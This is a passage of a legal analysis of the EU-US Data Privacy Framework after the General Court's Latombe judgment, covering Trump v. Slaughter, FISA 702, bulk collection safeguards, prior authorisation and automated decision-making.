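Three weeks before that meeting, the US Supreme Court had changed the law on independent agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The case arose from the dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A statute allowed the President to remove FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Six of the nine justices held that this protection violates the separation of powers, because the FTC exercises executive power and the President must be able to control those who exercise it on his behalf.

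The FTC can act against a company that breaks the privacy promises it made when it joined the framework, but it has no authority over intelligence agencies and no role in a complaint to the DPRC. The GDPR also separates redress from enforcement. When the European Commission assesses a country, it must consider whether people have effective redress, which is the DPRC's job, and whether independent authorities enforce the data protection rules, which is largely the FTC's.

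On the day of the ruling, noyb said in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the framework's entire structure had collapsed. The group counted 259 references to the FTC in the adequacy decision, and Schrems called on the Commission to withdraw the decision in an orderly way. noyb also argued that the DPRC is an executive body whose independence rests on an order that Trump can change at any moment.

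That last point is correct, but it was just as correct before *Slaughter*. For the ruling to weaken the DPRC, it would have to stop the executive from protecting the DPRC's judges against dismissal. Christakis, Propp and Swire, in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*, give three reasons why it does not:

- The justices struck down a limit that Congress had placed on the President. The DPRC's judges owe their protection to limits that the executive placed on itself, and under *United States v. Nixon*, the Watergate case, such a regulation binds the executive while it is in force.
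- The justices expressly left open whether judges of courts outside the ordinary federal judiciary may have protection from dismissal.
- The DPRC's judges are "inferior officers", whom a department head appoints to a narrow task, and older rulings that allow such officers protection still stand.

The argument from self-imposed limits is the strongest. It also suggests that basing the DPRC on a regulation, which seemed a weakness, is now an advantage, because a statute protecting its judges would be more exposed to challenge. The argument about inferior officers is weaker. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that patent judges whose decisions no superior could review had more power than inferior officers may have. The DPRC's decisions are also final, a feature adopted because the Court of Justice had objected to an Ombudsperson who could not bind the agencies. Christakis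 and colleagues do not discuss *Arthrex*. They are also defending a design they helped to develop in 2022, though this does not make their reading of *Slaughter* wrong.

Propp had been more worried in November 2025, when he told the Cross-Border Data Forum that the DPRC's independence "may become untenable" if the Supreme Court adopted a very strong theory of presidential control. The justices moved far toward such a theory but did not decide the question that matters most for the DPRC.

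The President can still revoke Executive Order 14086 at any time. Nash thinks this is unlikely because it would raise costs for business, but notes that Trump revoked more than 80 orders on the first day of his second term.

The European Data Protection Board took a narrower position than noyb. In a letter to McGrath dated 31 July, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, the Board's chair, Talus (2026), asked the Commission to "closely assess" whether the ruling affects the functioning of the adequacy decision. She noted that the adequacy decision expressly relies on the protection from dismissal that FTC commissioners have now lost. The letter does not mention the DPRC.

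The Commission had not announced a conclusion by 19 November 2026. At a conference that Duball covered, Louisa Klingvall, acting head of the Commission's data flows unit, spoke of an "ongoing assessment" with US officials. She said that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the US Department of Commerce, saw no practical impact. He said that the FTC can still enforce companies' commitments and that most complaints should be resolved before they reach it.

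Klingvall's distinction holds for the DPRC. Greenstein's reply, about whether the FTC still has powers and how often it needs to use them, does not address the data protection board's concern about the FTC's independence. Schrems said in August that his lawyers were drafting a new challenge based on *Slaughter*, but he had not filed it by the time of the conference.

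## Surveillance, bulk collection and companies' use of data

Latombe's plea on Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter concerned what US intelligence agencies may collect and whether they need independent approval first. A complaint to the DPRC comes after the surveillance has taken place. US law has separate rules for data that agencies obtain from companies inside the United States and data that they intercept abroad, and this distinction affected the court's answer.

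### How FISA 702 works

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA 702), which Congress added in 2008, lets US intelligence agencies obtain foreigners' communications with the help of American service providers. The agencies may target only non-US persons whom they reasonably believe to be abroad, and only to acquire foreign intelligence, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026). A target can be a person, a group or a foreign power that uses a "selector", such as an email address or phone number. Foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign country that relates to the conduct of US foreign affairs, so a European can become a target without being suspected of wrongdoing. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025,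 according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

As the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification with procedures for choosing targets, handling what the agencies collect and searching it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, made up of eleven federal judges, reviews these procedures and can authorise surveillance under them for up to a year, but it does not approve individual targets. Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* lists terrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and the international drug trade as the subjects the court had approved by early 2026.

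The government then sends directives to providers, which must hand over the targets' communications. These can include emails, photos and device backups in cloud storage. A provider may challenge a directive before the surveillance court, but the court can hold it in contempt if it disobeys an order to comply. In April 2024 Congress widened the definition of a provider to include almost any service company with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. This change came nine months after the adequacy decision, so it could not count in Latombe's case.

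FISA 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection did not stop. Existing authorisations remain valid until they expire, and the surveillance court approved the latest ones on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that campaigns for surveillance reform. They therefore run until March 2027. In November, the Attorney General and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA wrote to Congress asking it to restore the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described an attempt to restore it through the annual defence bill. The outcome was still open on 18 November.

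Opponents of a simple renewal, including Senator Ron Wyden, want a warrant requirement (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). This would protect Americans whose messages the agencies search, but not users in France. A permanent lapse would help Europeans more, because the government would then generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that two Senate committee chairs have already urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

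### Bulk collection outside the United States

Executive Order 12333 governs most of the National Security Agency's overseas collection, and the lapse of FISA 702 does not affect it, as the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, points out. Under the order, agencies intercept data themselves rather than compelling companies to hand it over, and this can include data on its way from Europe to an American company.

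Executive Order 14086 adds limits to this power. It defines bulk collection as the authorised collection of large quantities of signals intelligence that, for technical or operational reasons, is acquired without discriminants such as specific identifiers or selection terms. The EU General Court found that the agencies may carry out only targeted collection inside the United States. Abroad, they must prioritise targeted collection, and may collect in bulk only to advance a validated intelligence priority that targeted collection cannot reasonably serve.

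The order also requires intelligence agencies to use technical measures that minimize irrelevant data. They may collect data in bulk for six purposes: protection against terrorism, espionage, weapons of mass destruction, cyber threats, threats to US or allied personnel, and transnational crime. Later searches of the data must serve the same purposes. Like all signals intelligence, bulk collection must be necessary and proportionate, and agencies may not use it to suppress political criticism or give American companies a competitive advantage.

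The limits in Executive Order 14086 apply to bulk collection under Executive Order 12333, and in *Schrems II* the Court of Justice held that surveillance under the older order went beyond what was strictly necessary. Nash therefore understates how far the framework and the judgment address the older order, writing that the framework does not explicitly deal with it and that *Schrems II* mentioned it only in passing.

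Latombe's application, written in French, complained of both *collecte en vrac* (bulk collection) and *collecte massive*. The Commission used the second term for generalised collection without limits or safeguards, which US law does not permit anywhere. Because Latombe's detailed arguments concerned only bulk collection, the General Court limited the plea to bulk collection of data in transit from the EU to companies in the framework. It excluded any data that American or European agencies might collect on EU territory.

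### The short answer on FISA 702

Latombe argued that FISA 702 lets US agencies collect foreigners' data in bulk. The General Court dismissed this argument, reasoning that FISA 702 authorises only targeted collection and was therefore irrelevant to a plea about bulk collection.

That is correct under the legal definitions, but the word "targeted" makes the surveillance sound narrower than it is. According to the law firm Fieldfisher, the National Security Agency's Upstream programme copies and filters vast quantities of data from the internet's cables and switches. The collection counts as targeted if the filter looks for selectors, although the system has also handled the messages of people who are not targets. The judgment records no argument from Latombe on this point.

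Targeted surveillance can also fail the EU's test. In *Schrems II*, the Court of Justice objected that the surveillance court checked whether FISA 702 programmes served to acquire foreign intelligence, but not whether the agencies had properly targeted individuals. Executive Order 14086 has since added requirements of necessity and proportionality and a route for complaints, but the surveillance court still does not approve individual targets. The General Court did not rule on whether these additions are enough.

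Latombe is largely responsible for the lack of a direct ruling on FISA 702, because he built his plea around bulk collection. In the judgment's heading, the court attributed a different argument to him, that the safeguards of Executive Order 14086 do not cover FISA 702. It did not answer that argument directly, though it later noted that the order's basic requirements apply to all signals intelligence, which Latombe did not dispute. None of the four grounds of appeal listed in the Official Journal of the European Union contests the dismissal of this plea, so a ruling on FISA 702 will probably have to wait for another case.

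### Whether *Schrems II* requires approval in advance

The parties agreed that US agencies do not need prior authorisation from a court or an administrative authority to collect data in bulk, but disagreed about whether this makes US protection inadequate.

Latombe relied first on paragraph 183 of *Schrems II*, where the Court of Justice criticised access to data in transit under Executive Order 12333 without any judicial review. The General Court replied that this paragraph does not require prior authorisation. It read the paragraph together with paragraphs 186 to 197 and concluded that the decision authorising bulk collection must at least be open to judicial review afterwards, and that the DPRC provides this review. Nash thinks Latombe confused judicial review with prior authorisation.

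The reading of paragraph 183 is sound, because a court that objects to the absence of any review has not said which kind it requires. The claim that the DPRC supplies the missing review is harder to defend. Paragraph 183 concerns keeping the scope of surveillance within clear limits, whereas paragraphs 186 to 197 concern individuals' remedies. The DPRC rules on individual complaints, and it is not obvious that this amounts to reviewing the decision to start a bulk operation, which the General Court itself said must be reviewable.

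The court also relied on the limits in Executive Order 14086, which deal with scope more directly. Before the Director of National Intelligence proposes an intelligence priority to the President, the CLPO must assess whether it serves a legitimate objective and takes proper account of privacy. This check takes place in advance, but an official in the Director's own office carries it out, and it covers the priority rather than a particular operation.

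### The two *La Quadrature du Net* judgments

Latombe also cited an October 2020 judgment in a case brought by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, and others. In it, the Court of Justice accepted that a state may make telecoms operators collect traffic and location data in real time, but only about people with a suspected link to terrorism, and only after review by a court or an independent administrative body. The General Court found this irrelevant because bulk collection by foreign agencies is a different situation.

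Bulk collection differs from following a few suspects in real time, but the difference does not clearly help the Commission. If agencies need approval before they follow a few suspects, it seems odd that they need none before they collect the data of large numbers of people who are not suspected of anything. One possible reply is that following a known person in real time intrudes more deeply on that person than the initial interception of bulk data does. The General Court did not make this comparison.

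Another part of the 2020 judgment is more useful to the Commission. When a state faces a serious threat to national security, the Court of Justice allows it to order operators to retain everyone's traffic and location data for a limited time, provided that a court or an independent body with binding powers can effectively review the order. That passage does not expressly require review in advance, but it does require review of the order itself, which again raises the question of whether individual complaints to the DPRC are enough.

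The General Court asked the parties about a second *La Quadrature du Net* judgment, from April 2024, on a French authority that pursues online copyright infringement. The Court of Justice held that the authority may identify the person behind an IP address without prior review if it learns nothing about the person's communications, but that it needs such review before linking that identity to the file the person shared and sending them a letter about their unlawful conduct. The General Court again distinguished the case on its facts, because it concerned copyright enforcement rather than foreign intelligence.

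But the Court of Justice had tied the need for prior review to how seriously the access interferes with private life, and bulk interception is not a minor interference. National security can justify more interference than copyright enforcement can, which might explain a different result, but the General Court did not rely on that reasoning. Nash fairly calls its framing of the principles "quite narrow" and adds that the Court of Justice might not follow it.

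### *Big Brother Watch* and the first stage of interception

The best authority for Latombe was *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*, a 2021 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg on British bulk interception. The EU's Charter takes account of Strasbourg case law on private life, and the General Court accepted that the judgment was relevant. Strasbourg had described bulk interception as a gradual process with four stages:

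1. The agency intercepts and initially retains the communications of many people, with the associated data.
2. It applies selectors to find communications that may be of interest.
3. Analysts examine the selected material.
4. The agency keeps the results and uses them, for example in a report or by sharing them with another service.

The European Court of Human Rights did not forbid bulk interception and gave states a wide choice of systems, but it required safeguards throughout the process. An independent body must authorise the operation at the outset, when its object and scope are being set. The operation must be supervised, and independently reviewed afterwards. The law must also ensure that the measures taken at each stage are necessary and proportionate. The authorisation need not list every selector, which would be impractical, but it must at least identify the types or categories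 of selectors. The court also said that the need for safeguards grows as the process advances and is greatest when an analyst reads somebody's messages.

The General Court relied on that last point. It placed the collection that Latombe challenged in the first stage, where the need for safeguards is smaller, and treated prior authorisation as one safeguard among several. It then listed the safeguards the United States has instead, including the rules in Executive Order 14086, the DPRC, the PCLOB, inspectors general and committees of Congress. It held that, given these safeguards together, the lack of prior authorisation did not by itself make US protection inadequate.

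This is the weakest step in the General Court's reasoning on surveillance. The European Court of Human Rights did say that safeguards matter more at the later stages, but it also required independent authorisation at the outset, when the first stage begins. That requirement still applies even if the first stage needs fewer safeguards overall. The Strasbourg court also called the safeguards the cornerstone of a lawful system when "taken together", so it did not offer prior authorisation and later review as alternatives.

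In the British case, the European Court of Human Rights viewed favourably both the independent commissioner who oversaw interception and the tribunal that heard complaints. It still found a violation because they did not make up for three defects, including the lack of independent authorisation. The General Court relied on a quite similar-looking American combination of oversight and complaints, but did not explain why this was sufficient when the British system was not.

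The court was also inconsistent about what happens after bulk collection. It said that selecting, reading and sharing the data fell outside Latombe's action, which kept the need for safeguards low. Yet the American rules it counted in the Commission's favour include limits on searching the data.

The Commission's best defence is that the European Court of Human Rights' rules bind European states, while the adequacy test requires the United States to offer only essentially equivalent protection, possibly by other means. That allows for a different kind of authorising body, or perhaps for unusually strong controls elsewhere. It is harder to see how review after the event can be equivalent to prior authorisation, which is meant to stop an unjustified operation before it starts.

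### The data protection board's opinion

Latombe's last argument for prior authorisation came from Opinion 5/2023 of the European Data Protection Board, which had stressed its importance when commenting on the draft adequacy decision. (The French judgment abbreviates the Board as CEPD, and one of its headings mistakenly attributes the opinion to the European Data Protection Supervisor, a separate body with the same French initials.)

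The General Court answered that the Board's opinion does not bind the Commission, and that the Board had not treated the lack of prior authorisation as decisive in itself. Under paragraph 165 of the opinion, the assessment depends on all the circumstances, including later judicial review and redress. Both answers are convincing, so although the opinion supports Latombe's concern, it is not enough to establish his legal conclusion.

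He did not renew this argument on appeal. According to the notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, he alleges in his third ground that the General Court made three errors of law, in its treatment of *Schrems II*, the two *La Quadrature du Net* judgments and *Big Brother Watch*. The Court of Justice can review all three without re-examining the facts about American law. His strongest argument on surveillance is the alleged error over *Big Brother Watch*.

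### Purposes that the President can add in secret

The President can update the list of six permitted purposes of bulk collection in response to new national security needs, such as a new or heightened threat. The Director of National Intelligence must publish any change unless the President decides that publication would endanger national security.

Latombe argued that this breaks the rule in *Roman Zakharov v Russia*, a 2015 European Court of Human Rights judgment on secret surveillance. Under that judgment, a law that permits interference with private life must be accessible to the people it affects and foreseeable in its effects. Clear rules must limit an agency's power to intercept people's calls, though people need not be able to predict when it will do so.

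The General Court found no conflict with *Zakharov*. The President can update the permitted purposes only when new security needs arise, the updates are normally public, and the other safeguards still apply if a purpose is kept secret. People affected can also complain to the CLPO and then to the DPRC.

These limits are real, but they do not make a secret purpose accessible to anyone outside the government. People can learn from the published order only that an unpublished purpose may exist. Earlier in the judgment, the court gave the six purposes as one reason why the rules on bulk collection are clear and precise, so a power to extend the list secretly weakens that finding too. The DPRC could check whether an agency had stayed within a secret purpose, but it is less clear that it could reject the purpose itself.

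In his fourth ground of appeal, Latombe alleges contradictory reasoning and an error of law on this point. The notice does not identify the contradiction, but he may mean that the court called the updates "not secret" and in the same sentence accepted that the President can keep them secret.

### Decisions by algorithm

The other two pleas concerned companies' use of data, and neither is part of the appeal. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. The right has exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. Latombe objected that the adequacy decision contains no equivalent right.

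The General Court replied that the GDPR itself usually still applies. It covers a company in the EU that makes such a decision, a foreign contractor that makes it on that company's behalf, and a foreign company that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. The court thought this left uncovered only companies in the framework that collect data directly in the EU without offering goods or services to people there or monitoring their behaviour.

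That list seems incomplete. A European company can also send data to an American company that uses the data for its own purposes and may have no dealings with people in the EU that would bring it under the GDPR. The court did not discuss this ordinary use of the framework.

For cases outside the GDPR, the court pointed to sector-specific US laws. The Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act give consumers some explanation of decisions and a way to contest them. Civil rights and housing laws protect people against discriminatory models. Latombe said that such laws could not replace a general right, but the court held that US protection need not take the same form. The court applied the adequacy test reasonably if these laws cover the decisions that matter most, and Latombe did not dispute the Commission's account of them.

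Latombe's objection to the evidence was stronger. The Commission relied on a study it had commissioned in 2018, which found no evidence that companies in the Privacy Shield were making fully automated decisions about people whose data they had received. Latombe objected that the study concerned the Privacy Shield, which the Court of Justice had since struck down, and that it predated the very rapid growth of automated services based on artificial intelligence.

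The court answered that nothing in the study had led to the Privacy Shield's invalidation, and that a Commission report of October 2019 had confirmed the study's findings. It also held that Latombe had produced no evidence of such decisions after 2018 and had not adequately explained why developments in AI would make the study irrelevant.

The 2019 report does not answer the objection, since it too was almost four years old when the Commission adopted the adequacy decision. Under a strict review, the court might have asked why the Commission had nothing more recent on such a fast-changing technology. But Latombe had to do more than say that AI had advanced. Even a few examples of certified companies using AI to decide on loans or job applications would have made the age of the study much harder to dismiss.

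### Whether "using" data includes looking at it

Latombe argued that companies had no security duties under the framework when they merely consulted Europeans' data, because two lists of activities in its rules omit consultation. The framework's security principle applies to organisations that create, maintain, use or disseminate personal data. A company that leaves the framework must keep applying the principles for as long as it stores, uses or discloses data it received under the framework. Article 32 of the GDPR, by contrast, requires companies to protect the data they process with security measures suited to the risk, and the GDPR expressly defines processing to include consultation.

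The General Court held that the framework need not repeat the GDPR's wording and that its terms cover a wide range of operations. It added that "using" data includes consulting it, because nobody can use data without first having access to it.

The last argument is slightly faulty, since a person can look at a file without using it. The result is still right, because the security principle expressly requires protection against unlawful consultation, and a company that keeps data on its servers has to secure it whether or not an employee opens the file.
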